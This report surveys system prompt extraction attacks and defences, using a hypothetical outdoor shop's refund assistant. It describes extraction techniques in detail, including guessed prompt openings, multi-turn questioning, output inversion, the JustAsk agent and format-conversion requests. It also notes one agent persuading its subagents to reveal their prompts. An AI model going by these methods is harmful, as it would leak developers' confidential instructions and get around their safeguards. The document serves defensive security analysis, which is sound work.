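There appears to be no published experiment that gives the same attacker the true prompt, a false prompt or no prompt and compares the results on current models. Such an experiment is feasible. Using Fernhill as one of many simulated businesses, the three conditions could look like this:

| Condition | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| True prompt | Fernhill's exact system prompt and the shop's public web pages |
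| False prompt | A prompt of similar length and layout with a different refund limit, tool name and set of rules, and the same web pages |
| No prompt | Only the web pages |

The attacker would be the same language model in every condition, with the same goal, instructions, and limits on messages and computing time. It would write its own attacks, which avoids the main problem with the chatbot test, where the researchers wrote a different request for each condition. In the first two conditions, its prompt would be presented to the attacker as genuine.

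The false prompt makes it possible to divide the total benefit into two parts:

```txt
true − none = (true − false) + (false − none)
```

The difference in success between the true prompt and a plausible false one is the benefit of having correct information. The difference between the false prompt and no prompt is the effect of having any plausible prompt, which might give the attacker ideas or mislead it. Suppose attacks succeeded 50% of the time with the true prompt, 35% with the false one and 30% with none. Correct information would then account for 15 of the 20 points gained. If the false prompt did as well as the true one, secrecy would protect very little, because an attacker could write a plausible prompt instead.

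The experimenters would have to specify exactly what the attacker can see. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is a good model. Its attacker receives the user's task, the agent's public role and a description of the tool it wants the agent to use, but has no access to the agent's internal workings. A test of Fernhill would also have to specify whether the attacker may practise on a private copy of the assistant. An experiment that allows practice measures everything the prompt makes possible, while one that forbids it measures only the value of the information. Running both would show how much rehearsal adds.

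The definition of success matters just as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that one type of jailbreak succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program looked for keywords in the answers and 2.7% when a language model judged them. Fernhill's test could avoid this problem because a few lines of code can check whether the assistant requested a refund above $200. The paper also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. The experiment should therefore report success after one attempt and after several, with the same number of attempts in each condition.

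The experiment would also need about 350 independent cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting an increase as small as the 4.1 points from correct names would take about 1,200 per condition. These numbers are practical for simulated businesses. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tested one small model with 100 different system prompts and ran the same 2,622 attack messages against each. Longer conversations would cost more to run, but an experiment on Fernhill's scale would need far fewer of them.

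The prompts should vary in length and in how much of their content is already public. Testing attackers and targets of different strengths would also be useful, because knowing the prompt could help one kind of attacker a lot and another not at all, and an average would not show the difference.

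## If the prompt stays on the server, can users still get it out of the model?

If Fernhill's server composes the prompt, customers can't find it in the browser. But the server still sends the prompt to the model with every request, and the model can repeat it, so customers can try to recover it through the chat window. They often partly succeed, but they seldom get the exact wording and usually can't tell which parts are right.

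### Asking for the prompt

The simplest method is to ask the model for its instructions. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that simple requests recovered supposedly secret system messages from chatbots including Claude and Bing Chat. Developers have since trained models to refuse many such requests.

According to *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), such training can't remove the underlying weakness. A model has to repeat parts of its input to summarise a document or pick out its main points, so developers can't take away its ability to repeat text without making it much less useful. They can only train it to refuse requests that look like attempts to get the prompt, and attackers respond by disguising their requests.

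One disguise is to present the request as a harmless task, such as translating text or converting it to another format. Another is to guess how the prompt begins and have the model continue from there. Fernhill's prompt opens with "You are the customer assistant of Fernhill Outdoor", which a stranger could easily guess. *You Can't Steal Nothing* reports using this method to get system prompts from models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5. The attacker can use whatever the model reveals to write a more accurate opening for the next attempt.

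An attacker can also spread the request over several messages. They might first ask which topics the assistant covers, then what it declines to do, then how it decides what to decline. Each question sounds reasonable coming from a customer and seems to follow naturally from the last answer.

### Inferring the prompt from ordinary answers

In a second family of methods, the attacker doesn't ask for the prompt. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) introduced one of these methods, output2prompt. The attacker collects many answers to normal questions, joins them and gives them to a separate model trained to predict which prompt produced them. At Fernhill, the questions could be about a tent, a late delivery and a faulty stove.

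Refusal training offers little protection here because the requests don't look suspicious. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that even asking the assistant how it can help may reveal the role and restrictions in its prompt. Ordinary customers ask this too, so Fernhill can't simply block the question.

However, ordinary answers reveal an assistant's general purpose more readily than its details. In its developers' tests, output2prompt's reconstructions were close in meaning to the real prompts, but when Li and colleagues tested it, it recovered almost none of the tool names, specialist terms and rules. These findings can both be true, because a description of a polite assistant for a camping shop is similar in meaning to Fernhill's prompt even if it omits the $200 limit and `issue_refund`.

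### JustAsk's 41 targets

Zheng and colleagues automated the questioning with an AI agent called JustAsk. It has 28 techniques, half of which use a single message and half a sequence of messages. The researchers wrote the techniques by hand, and the agent learns which ones work best on a particular target. Before each attempt, it gives every technique a score and picks the highest:

```txt
score = success rate so far + √2 × √(ln N / n)
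```

N is the total number of attempts on the target, and n is the number that used this technique. The second part of the score is larger for techniques that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. One technique succeeded in three of its six attempts, so it scores about 1.38. Another failed in its only attempt but scores about 2.15, so the agent tries it again.

To see whether this selection helped, the researchers tested JustAsk on Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt they knew. JustAsk's similarity score, out of 1, was 0.76 with three attempts, 0.87 with five and 0.89 with ten. An agent that simply asked for the prompt scored 0.80 regardless of the number of attempts. So choosing techniques helped only after the first few attempts.

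They first targeted Claude Code, which has a main agent and several subagents for tasks such as planning or searching files. The main agent disclosed its prompt as soon as the researchers asked. The subagents refused at first, but the main agent persuaded them to reveal theirs.

The researchers next used JustAsk on 41 models from many companies, with up to 20 attempts on each. They report success on all 41, though some types of model took more turns (a message and its reply) than others:

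| Type of model | Number tested | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only through an API | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open-weight | 23 | 2.4 |
| Versions that other developers had trained further | 6 | 1.3 |

A single question inviting the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough to get the system prompt out of 33 of the models. The other eight needed a sequence of messages, and GPT-5.2-codex took 11 turns.

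### Did it really recover 41 prompts?

The claim of 100% success depends on an unusual criterion. The researchers didn't know most of the true prompts, so they checked whether a model's answers agreed with each other:

```txt
consistency = (agreement between repeated uses of one technique
               + agreement between different techniques) / 2
```

A score of at least 0.7 counted as a success. The lowest of the 41 scores was 0.715, so a slightly stricter threshold would have produced some failures. Thirty models would have met a threshold of 0.80, and only 19 would have met 0.85.

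A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Step3, made by StepFun, named three different developers depending on the technique, yet its score of 0.77 counted as a success. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer at least once. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on text written by other companies' models. If so, at least the wrong names came from training and not from a hidden prompt, since a company is unlikely to tell its own model that a competitor made it.

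The quality of the recovered text is a better guide to what JustAsk achieved:

| Quality | Share of models | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim: the actual text of the prompt | 2% | 1 |
| Strong: specific rules and an order of priority | 29% | 12 |
| Weak: the model's identity and generic guidelines | 68% | 28 |

The weak recoveries are little evidence of what a hidden prompt contains. Most models can describe themselves as helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with crime because companies train them to behave that way.

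Some of the models may not have had a hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Developers who use models this way normally supply the system prompt themselves. A provider or a chat template may add its own instructions, but the researchers don't show that this happened for each of the 41 models.

Two of their conversation records add to the doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document, which would be correct if the request contained no system prompt. The agent finally asked GPT-5.2-codex for templates as "fictional examples", and the model may have made them up.

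The researchers defend their criterion with a separate test in which consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. But that test used models with known prompts, so it can't show what happens when there is no prompt to find. A useful control would be to run JustAsk on a model with no system prompt. If the model still gave consistent descriptions of its instructions, a high consistency score would be poor evidence of a successful extraction.

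### What happened when the true prompt was known

Two comparisons with known prompts give better evidence that JustAsk can work. Its version of Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published, and correctly included a policy tag and subscription details. Its version of the prompt for one of Claude Code's subagents had a similarity of 0.94 to text that others had taken from the npm package. Both were easy targets, though, because Grok didn't refuse and Claude Code's main agent complied from the start.

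A third comparison is much weaker. The researchers argue that the extractions look genuine because 91% contain explicit rules about priority, as real prompts often do. However, their results table shows this feature for only 12 of the 41 models.

They also tested five assistants that people actually use, four of which run in a command-line interface (CLI), where users type commands as text. The table compares JustAsk with Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests:

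| Assistant | JustAsk | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 | 0.589 |
| Cursor | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| Perplexity | 0.680 | 0.450 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 | 0.455 |

The code of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI is public, so the researchers could look up their system prompts. The researchers don't explain where they got the true prompts of the other three.

The five scores suggest that questioning can recover much of a real prompt's meaning, but they don't show how many of its useful details survive. A similarity of 0.67 doesn't mean JustAsk recovered two-thirds of the prompt. In the defence test by Li and colleagues, similarity stayed high even though the recovered text contained few of the prompt's important keywords. The five scores would be easier to interpret if there were also a score for a plausible guess by someone who had never used the assistant.

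### Telling the model not to reveal the prompt

The cheapest defence is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to keep it confidential. Zheng and colleagues compared this with a longer instruction that describes the extraction techniques they used and gives the model a standard refusal. The table shows the similarity between the true prompt and what JustAsk recovered:

| Model | No instruction | "Do not reveal" | Attack-aware |
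|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The short instruction lowered the average by 6%, and the attack-aware one by 18%. The attack-aware instruction is about 2,500 characters long, more than six times the length of Fernhill's entire prompt, and the developer pays to send it with every request.

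This test favoured the attack-aware instruction because it listed the same techniques that JustAsk used. The agent could switch between them, but the researchers didn't write new techniques to get around the instruction. A real attacker who knew about the instruction could look for a technique it didn't list.

The scores may also make both defences look less effective than they are. The researchers built the test prompts from text they had extracted from the models, including general principles about safety and honesty. A model could describe itself in those terms without revealing anything from the prompt. The scores, which all stayed above 0.5, are therefore weaker evidence of leakage than the researchers suggest.

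### Output filters and optimised instructions

An output filter runs on the server and checks each answer before the customer sees it. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) tested a filter that blocks any answer containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It also developed a different defence, a short protective text that the developer adds to the end of the system prompt. A language model writes this text and improves it by trial and error.

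To find a good text, a model proposes five candidates, and a program tests each one against 50 extraction requests and a set of normal questions. It measures leakage by finding the longest sequence of prompt words that also appears in the answer in the same order, ignoring any words in between:

```txt
leakage = words in that sequence / words in the prompt
```

Suppose the prompt were only "Never discuss the orders of other customers" and the assistant answered, "I never discuss orders from other customers." Five of the prompt's seven words appear in the same order, so the leakage is 5/7, or about 71%. The program gives most weight to the extraction requests that reveal the most. It also heavily penalises any text that lowers the quality of normal answers below 90% of its original level. The model then receives the best candidates with their scores and writes five more. This repeats for up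 to ten rounds.

The researchers tested the defences on 30 prompts for applications such as customer support. They used 59 Raccoon requests, first in their original form and then with an added demand for the answer in a particular language. These are the average success rates:

| Model | Requests | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Output filter | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Original | 42% | 28% | 18% | 8% |
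| | With translation | 35% | Not reported | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Original | 59% | 51% | 3% | 5% |
| | With translation | 59% | Not reported | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | 27% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| | With translation | 17% | Not reported | 11% | 3% |

The filter worked well on two of the models until the attacker requested a translation. A French version of the prompt shares almost no five-word sequences with the English one, so the filter lets it through. The filter needs no training and little computing power, but the server has to hold back text it would otherwise show as the model writes it.

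A filter can also block harmless answers. If a customer asked what Fernhill's assistant could do, it might reply that it can "answer questions about products, deliveries and returns". Those words appear in the prompt, so the filter would block the reply. An attacker could also take a blocked answer as a sign that their question had come close to revealing the prompt.

The optimised text was much more effective against translation. Creating it could take about 2,500 extraction requests per prompt, plus the normal questions, but the developer has to repeat this only if the prompt or model changes. After that, the main overhead is a few extra words in each request. Answers to normal questions stayed about as close to a set of reference answers as before.

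These results don't show that the optimised text would stop a determined attacker. The test requests were different from the ones used to develop the text, but nobody designed them to get around it. Jawad and Brunel also didn't test conversations with several turns. Their judge counted an extraction as successful only if it preserved the prompt's full meaning, so an answer that revealed only Fernhill's refund limit would not have counted.

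The percentages are also averages over individual requests, but an attacker can try many requests on the same assistant and needs only one to work. Even an average of 5% could therefore leave many prompts exposed to someone who tries all 59 requests.

### Requests for a different format

Some models refuse to state their instructions but will write them out as a configuration file. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested this in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*. They used 46 system prompts that contained secrets, such as keys and internal policies, and that the models had refused to reveal when asked directly. They requested the same information in formats such as YAML and TOML, which programmers use for settings, or in encodings such as Base64.

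As a defence, they had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt. The rewritten version replaced a general statement that the key was confidential with numbered rules. These banned revealing any part of the key and gave confidentiality priority over everything else in the conversation. The table shows how often four of the models leaked information before and after the change:

| Model | YAML | TOML | Base64 |
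|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% → 63% | 91% → 41% | 9% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% → 35% | 87% → 28% | 4% → 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 61% → 4% | 63% → 7% | 4% → 2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89% → 54% | 87% → 61% | 9% → 4% |

The models leaked the most when asked for formats that changed the text least. YAML keeps the original words and mainly changes their arrangement, whereas Base64 makes the text unreadable until someone decodes it. The researchers think the models treated the request as an ordinary formatting task. Small changes in wording also mattered. For example, asking for a TOML comment worked more often than asking for TOML.

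Rewriting the prompt takes little work because the developer does it once and doesn't have to retrain the model. It helped most on Gemini-2.5-flash and much less on LLaMA-3-8B, which leaked slightly more often afterwards in three of the 13 formats. Sahu and colleagues repeated the same format requests after rewriting the prompts but didn't test an attacker who had read the new rules. They also counted a leaked fragment or paraphrase as a successful attack, so their rates aren't comparable with those of Jawad and Brunel.

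The study tested seven models, but the published rates for the other three fit totals of only 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46. All seven are fairly small or old by today's standards, and the researchers deliberately left out models that reason before answering. Current reasoning models may recognise the disguised requests more often.

A filter and a rewritten prompt could complement each other. The filter should catch many YAML answers because they preserve the prompt's wording, and the models rarely complied with requests for Base64 anyway. Neither study tested this combination, and requests for a translation might still get past both.

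### Removing the readable text

Other defences replace the prompt with something the model can use but can't easily repeat. Before a model processes text, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *ProxyPrompt* (2026), Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues replace the embeddings of the real prompt with new ones that don't correspond to readable instructions. They adjust the numbers to reduce the sum of two errors:

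```txt
total error = difference from the original answers to normal questions
              + difference between the extracted text and a decoy sentence
```

The first part keeps the assistant doing its job, and the second trains it to produce an unrelated sentence when someone asks for its prompt. For Fernhill, the developer would need typical customer questions (the researchers used 100 for each prompt) and the model's normal answers to them.

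The researchers tested 88 prompts on three open-weight models, or 264 combinations. They sent 193 extraction requests to each combination and used another model to pick the answer most likely to contain the prompt. ProxyPrompt protected 94.7% of the combinations, while a five-word output filter protected 42.8%. The filter did worse here than in the tests by Jawad and Brunel, partly because this attacker could choose the best of many answers. That is a more realistic test than averaging over single attempts.

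Zhuang and colleagues also report that ProxyPrompt remained effective in conversations with several turns and against attacks adapted to it. It is one of the few defences here whose developers ran tests with adapted attacks. However, Zhuang and colleagues tested only three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that also replaces the prompt with a form that is hard to read. In one test, 105 requests to extract an ordinary prompt for a pirate character produced an average of 15.5 exact matches. The protected version revealed some of the character's style but left out critical instructions. The method lacks ProxyPrompt's second error term, so its training doesn't directly discourage the model from revealing the prompt.

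The method in *You Can’t Steal Nothing*, called SysVec, removes the prompt from the model's input altogether. It adds a fixed list of numbers, the system vector, to the model's internal state while the model is processing a message:

```txt
new state = normal state + strength × system vector
```

The researchers find the vector by comparing the model's answers with and without the written prompt, then adjusting the vector until the model is more likely to give the kind of answer it gives with the prompt. The model then has no prompt text to repeat, and not having to process the prompt with every message saves some computing time.

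All three methods need access to the model's internals. Fernhill could use them if it ran an open-weight model on its own server, but not if it sent text to a provider such as OpenAI. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could offer the conversion as a service without giving customers the model's weights. Fernhill would have to repeat the conversion whenever it changed the refund limit, but it can edit an ordinary prompt in seconds.

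Hiding the text also doesn't hide how the assistant behaves, so a customer could still find the refund limit by requesting different amounts.

### Is a server still better than a bundle?

Moving the prompt to a server makes it considerably harder to copy, even without any of these defences:

| | Prompt in the bundle | Prompt on the server |
|---|---|---|
| What a visitor can get | The exact text | Usually a partial paraphrase |
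| Messages to the assistant | None | One or more, often with several failed attempts |
| How a visitor can check it | Compare it with the request the browser sends | See whether the model's answers agree |
| What the developer can see | An ordinary visit to the page | The conversation, if the server keeps a record |

The paraphrase can leave out much of the prompt. Even the best extraction method that Li and colleagues tested missed most of the prompts' structural keywords. An attacker also has to work out which parts the model invented. If one answer puts Fernhill's refund limit at $200 and another at $250, the attacker may have to request a refund to learn which is right.

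A developer who keeps records of conversations may notice the attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a program that first checks each message for an obvious extraction attempt and then looks for suspicious connections between messages. It doesn't need access to the system prompt or the model's answers. Against two automated attacks, it limited exact recovery of the prompt to at most 1% and recovery of a matching passage to between 1% and 9%.

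Those attacks adapted their requests to the model's answers, but not to how AdvGuard works. An attacker who understood AdvGuard might spread the questions over several accounts to hide that they are connected. Someone who reads a bundle doesn't need such precautions, because they can save the file and search it without contacting the shop again.

Zheng and colleagues recovered prompts similar in meaning to Claude Code's originals by questioning its agents and comparing their answers, but anyone who opened the npm package could read the exact wording.

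## What can keeping a system prompt secret protect?

Moving a prompt to a server makes it harder to copy, but that only matters if the prompt contains something worth hiding. Leaking a database password is harmful in itself, while leaking Fernhill's instruction to be brief and polite does no harm. Most of what developers write in prompts falls between these two cases, because it helps an attacker indirectly.

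### OWASP's argument

OWASP takes a firm position in its entry on system prompt leakage, the seventh of ten risks in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Developers should not treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The entry gives four examples of what a leak might reveal, shown here with the likely use to an attacker:

| Example | Sample content | Use to an attacker |
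|---|---|---|
| Sensitive functionality | API keys, or the type of database behind a tool | Using the keys, or choosing attacks that suit that database |
| Internal rules | A bank's limits of $5,000 a day for transactions and $10,000 for loans | Trying to get around the limits |
| Filtering criteria | A fixed refusal for any request about another user | Rewording the request |
| Permissions and roles | A statement that administrators can modify user records | Trying to gain that role |

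OWASP argues that the real risk in such cases comes from the developer storing a secret in the wrong place, or letting the model make a decision that ordinary code should make, rather than from disclosure of the prompt.

According to OWASP, a bank customer who learns the daily limit can exceed it, but this is true only if the model enforces the limit. If the bank's payment software checks every transaction, knowing the limit doesn't help the customer exceed it. Without any check, even a customer who has never heard of the limit might exceed it by accident.

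The entry also says that rules like these should stay confidential, which is hard to reconcile with its advice not to treat the prompt as a secret. The simplest way to satisfy both is to leave confidential rules out of the prompt. Fernhill's assistant would then rely on the refund software to determine whether each request needs review.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, reports that the entry is now called Hidden Context Exposure and ranks eighth. The entry covers everything the application gives the model without showing the user, including tool definitions and policy documents that the software looks up during a conversation. It treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and rates its severity from informational to critical. It still advises developers to assume that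 attackers can discover the hidden text.

A vote among practitioners determined three-quarters of each risk's score in the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents determined the rest, so the ranking does not measure how much harm leaked prompts have caused.

### Sorting the contents of a prompt

How much secrecy helps depends on the type of content:

| Content | What disclosure costs | What secrecy does |
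|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Anyone can use them until the owner revokes them | Protects them, but a prompt can't guarantee it |
| Personal data in examples | A customer's privacy, permanently | Protects it, but a prompt can't guarantee it |
| Permission rules | An attacker learns which role to claim | No real protection |
| Business limits | Easier attacks, and more people asking for the maximum | A short delay |
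| Phrases to catch | The list stops working against anyone who has read it | A delay |
| Tool descriptions | An attacker learns exact names and parameters | A short delay |
| Commercially valuable wording | A competitor can copy the work | Protects it until someone extracts it |
| Embarrassing instructions | The company's reputation | A delay for the company, and no benefit to users |

Credentials and personal data depend entirely on secrecy, so they don't belong in a prompt that users may be able to extract. A customer's home address can't be revoked the way a stolen key can. If the prompt includes a sample order to teach the model a format, an invented order works as well as a real one.

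SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide, describes a support chatbot with a permission rule in its prompt. The rule sends customers with the tier ID `GOLD_42A` to a premium service and everyone else to the standard one. An attacker who extracts the prompt can use the ID to pretend to belong to the premium tier. The ID works as a password shared by every premium customer, and the model can't tell who is entitled to use it. If the application took each customer's tier from their login, knowing the ID would be useless. Hiding the rule doesn't make the chatbot safe, because an attacker can claim to be a premium customer without having read the prompt.

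A business limit can be worth hiding even from honest customers. Suppose Fernhill's prompt allowed a 15% discount for anyone who threatened to buy elsewhere. A customer who read this could simply make the threat, and the shop would lose money by discounting sales it would have made at full price. But customers can also find such a discount by haggling. Willison (2025), in *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. People persuaded it over the office chat to hand out many discount codes and to give away goods, including a tungsten cube.

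Hiding a list of suspicious phrases only delays attackers, because every refusal gives them a clue. In OWASP's example of a filtering rule, the fixed refusal reveals the rule to the user the first time the rule works.

Assistants also tend to reveal their tool descriptions in conversation. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, draws on research by the security company Akamai into more than 170 real assistants. An assistant could resist a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal which tools it had and what it would refuse. Meiri doesn't say how many did this. Akamai is also about to sell a detector for questions that draw out this information. Some of the information is hardly secret anyway, since customers already know that a shop paying refunds by chat must have a refund tool.

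Embarrassing instructions are different because secrecy may hide them from the people who need to know about them. If the prompt for Grok's therapist persona had stayed secret, xAI would have avoided criticism, but the persona's users would have had less reason to doubt its advice.

### Does Kerckhoffs's principle apply?

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. This is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Security engineers apply it to other systems when they warn against "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing a system's design.

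A modern cipher can meet this requirement because its key is practically impossible to guess. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. A wrong guess also doesn't show the attacker whether it was close.

Fernhill's refund limit is much easier to find. Suppose it could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000. A customer could ask whether a $500 refund needs review, then keep asking about the middle of the remaining range. If the assistant answered truthfully, ten questions would be enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The shop also can't change its refund policy every time a customer discovers the limit, as it could replace an exposed key.

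Kerckhoffs's principle works well for ordinary code. If Fernhill's server rejects every refund above $200 unless a staff member has logged in and approved it, reading the server's source code won't get a customer a larger refund. The staff's passwords serve as the key.

Nothing guarantees that a model will follow the $200 rule, and no secret key makes it more likely to. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, even simple attacks sometimes got models to exceed such limits. If an attacker learns the rule and finds wording that defeats it, nothing else stops the attack.

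This is why secrecy may still buy some time. Suppose each attacking message has a 2% chance of success without the prompt and 10% with it, and Fernhill blocks anyone who sends 20 suspicious messages. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of success before the block is:

```txt
chance = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

without the prompt (p = 0.02):  1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%
with the prompt    (p = 0.10):  1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 88%
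```

The 2% and 10% are invented, and nobody has measured the real difference well. In this example, the delay is only useful if somebody acts on it. If Fernhill never blocked anyone, a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed in both cases. Even with the block, losing to one attacker in three would be a poor result for a shop that pays out money.

A prompt can contain something closer to a key, such as a random separator that surrounds a customer's message and changes with every request. The method can be public because only the separator's current value has to be secret. But the separator doesn't make the model any more likely to obey the refund rule.

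Kerckhoffs's principle also doesn't require anyone to publish their design. Fernhill can build its refund system as if customers will read the prompt, while still preferring that they don't.

### Prompts as property

Willison sees little reason to protect prompts. Commenting on *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, he advised developers to think of a system prompt like the HTML and JavaScript they send to browsers, which people can read if they try hard enough. A prompt in a bundle is literally part of that JavaScript. The comparison is less convincing for a prompt on a server, where users usually get only a partial paraphrase.

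Jawad and Brunel take the opposite view. They call the prompt the "secret sauce" of many commercial products, the part that turns a general model into a specialised one. They also point to marketplaces for prompts, which give thieves a reason to steal them.

OpenAI's study mode, a ChatGPT feature for learners, shows that wording alone can make a product. According to Willison, OpenAI built it from instructions written with teachers and education experts. OpenAI made no obvious effort to hide them, and Willison got the same text each time he asked in a different way. Copying would probably do OpenAI little harm because it also has the model and many users. A small company that adds a prompt to another company's model has fewer other advantages if a competitor copies the prompt.

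Such a company might turn to trade-secret law. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue someone who acquires it by improper means. The statute, as quoted in Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

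A prompt in a public bundle would probably fail this test. Fernhill's server sends the text to everyone who opens the page, without requiring a login or any agreement. It would be hard to argue that the shop took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret, or that a visitor acted improperly by opening a file the shop sent them. Minifying or encoding the file would hardly help, since the browser's own tools get around both. This is an inference from the statute's wording, not a court ruling.

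A prompt kept on a server has a better claim to secrecy than one in browser code, though its owner may still have to show that the model doesn't reveal it. Bloomberg Law noted in March 2025 that if a model easily reveals information, that may indicate the information isn't secret.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

That comment was about a lawsuit between two companies whose chatbots answer doctors' questions. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed in a Massachusetts federal court on 26 February, called the company's system prompt a "crown jewel". It accused Pathway's chief medical officer of registering with another clinician's identification number and sending dozens of messages designed to extract the prompt.

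OpenEvidence said that, to keep the prompt secret, it had encrypted its code, trained its model to resist extraction and banned extraction attempts in its terms of use. It also said that employees signed confidentiality agreements and that only the few who worked on the prompt could see it. A developer who publishes the prompt in a bundle could hardly make the same case, even if the developer was careful in other ways.

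In the complaint, the plaintiff also tried to distinguish legitimate study of a rival's product from theft. It compared testing a competitor's chatbot to buying a rival's soda and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. Methods such as output2prompt blur this distinction because they try to infer the system prompt from the chatbot's ordinary answers.

Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case on 16 June 2025. It argued that OpenEvidence had never said what in its prompt was secret, even in a confidential filing. Pathway said general descriptions such as "blueprint" and "brain" were not enough, because a plaintiff has to separate what the law can protect from the rest. Fernhill would have the same difficulty, since most of its prompt could belong to any shop.

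Pathway's other main argument was that it hadn't obtained anything. The complaint concerned a single 15-minute chat, and Pathway said the chatbot had responded to the disputed questions by saying, in various ways, that they were outside its scope. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had acquired at least part of the prompt, but did so "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without direct knowledge. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* reports that OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint on 21 August.

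OpenEvidence withdrew the case before trial, on 23 October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence could still bring the claims again, and it planned to pursue them in its existing suit against Doximity.

But OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claims in that suit too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that a judge let claims including computer fraud and breach of contract proceed, along with counterclaims by Doximity. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* reported that OpenEvidence had also settled a third suit, against Veracity Health. The three suits are therefore unlikely to determine whether a system prompt can be a trade secret.

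### Companies that publish their prompts

Pathway's lawyers also pointed out that some leading AI companies, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts. This shows that a company can compete without hiding all of its instructions, though it doesn't prove that OpenEvidence's prompt had no value.

A company may not publish everything its model receives. In June 2025, Anthropic added a feature that lets applications built inside Claude send their own requests to the model. Willison found the crucial details about this feature in Claude's tool descriptions, which he had to extract from the model himself.

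xAI published Grok's prompts in a public code repository. Igor Babuschkin, then at the company, explained that it deliberately left them unprotected because users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. In July 2025, after Grok had begun posting antisemitic messages, Willison read the published prompt and guessed that an instruction about politically incorrect claims was to blame. Two days later, he noted that xAI had blamed different instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". That text had never appeared in the published prompts.

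Publishing an incomplete prompt can mislead the people it is supposed to inform. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it changed the prompt Grok was using. Later that month, xAI published the changes it made to stop Grok from searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, so outsiders could see how it had tried to fix the problem.

Developers have their own reasons to want this openness. In August 2025, Willison found signs that OpenAI was adding a hidden system prompt to GPT-5, even when developers supplied their own instructions. A leaked version, which he thought was probably accurate but couldn't confirm, included the date and a default level of detail for answers. If Fernhill used such a model, its assistant could be following instructions Fernhill had never seen.

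Whether publishing a system prompt leads to more attacks is still unclear. Willison's posts describe what companies disclosed and what went wrong, but they don't include counts of attacks before and after publication. Such counts would be hard to interpret, because people were already extracting and sharing these prompts, and companies often change their models at the same time. They would also be a poor guide for Fernhill, because an attacker gains little from reading that study mode should act like a patient teacher, while Fernhill's prompt describes a tool that pays out money.

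## How should a web application be built if its prompt will become known?

A shop can let customers read its assistant's prompt as long as the prompt doesn't decide who gets money. OWASP advises developers to enforce permissions in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. For Fernhill, this means moving the prompt and the conversation to the server and having the refund function check every request.

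### Rebuilding Fernhill's assistant

The page now sends only the customer's words:

```js
await fetch("/api/chat", {
  method: "POST",
  headers: { "Content-Type": "application/json" },
  body: JSON.stringify({ message }),
});
```

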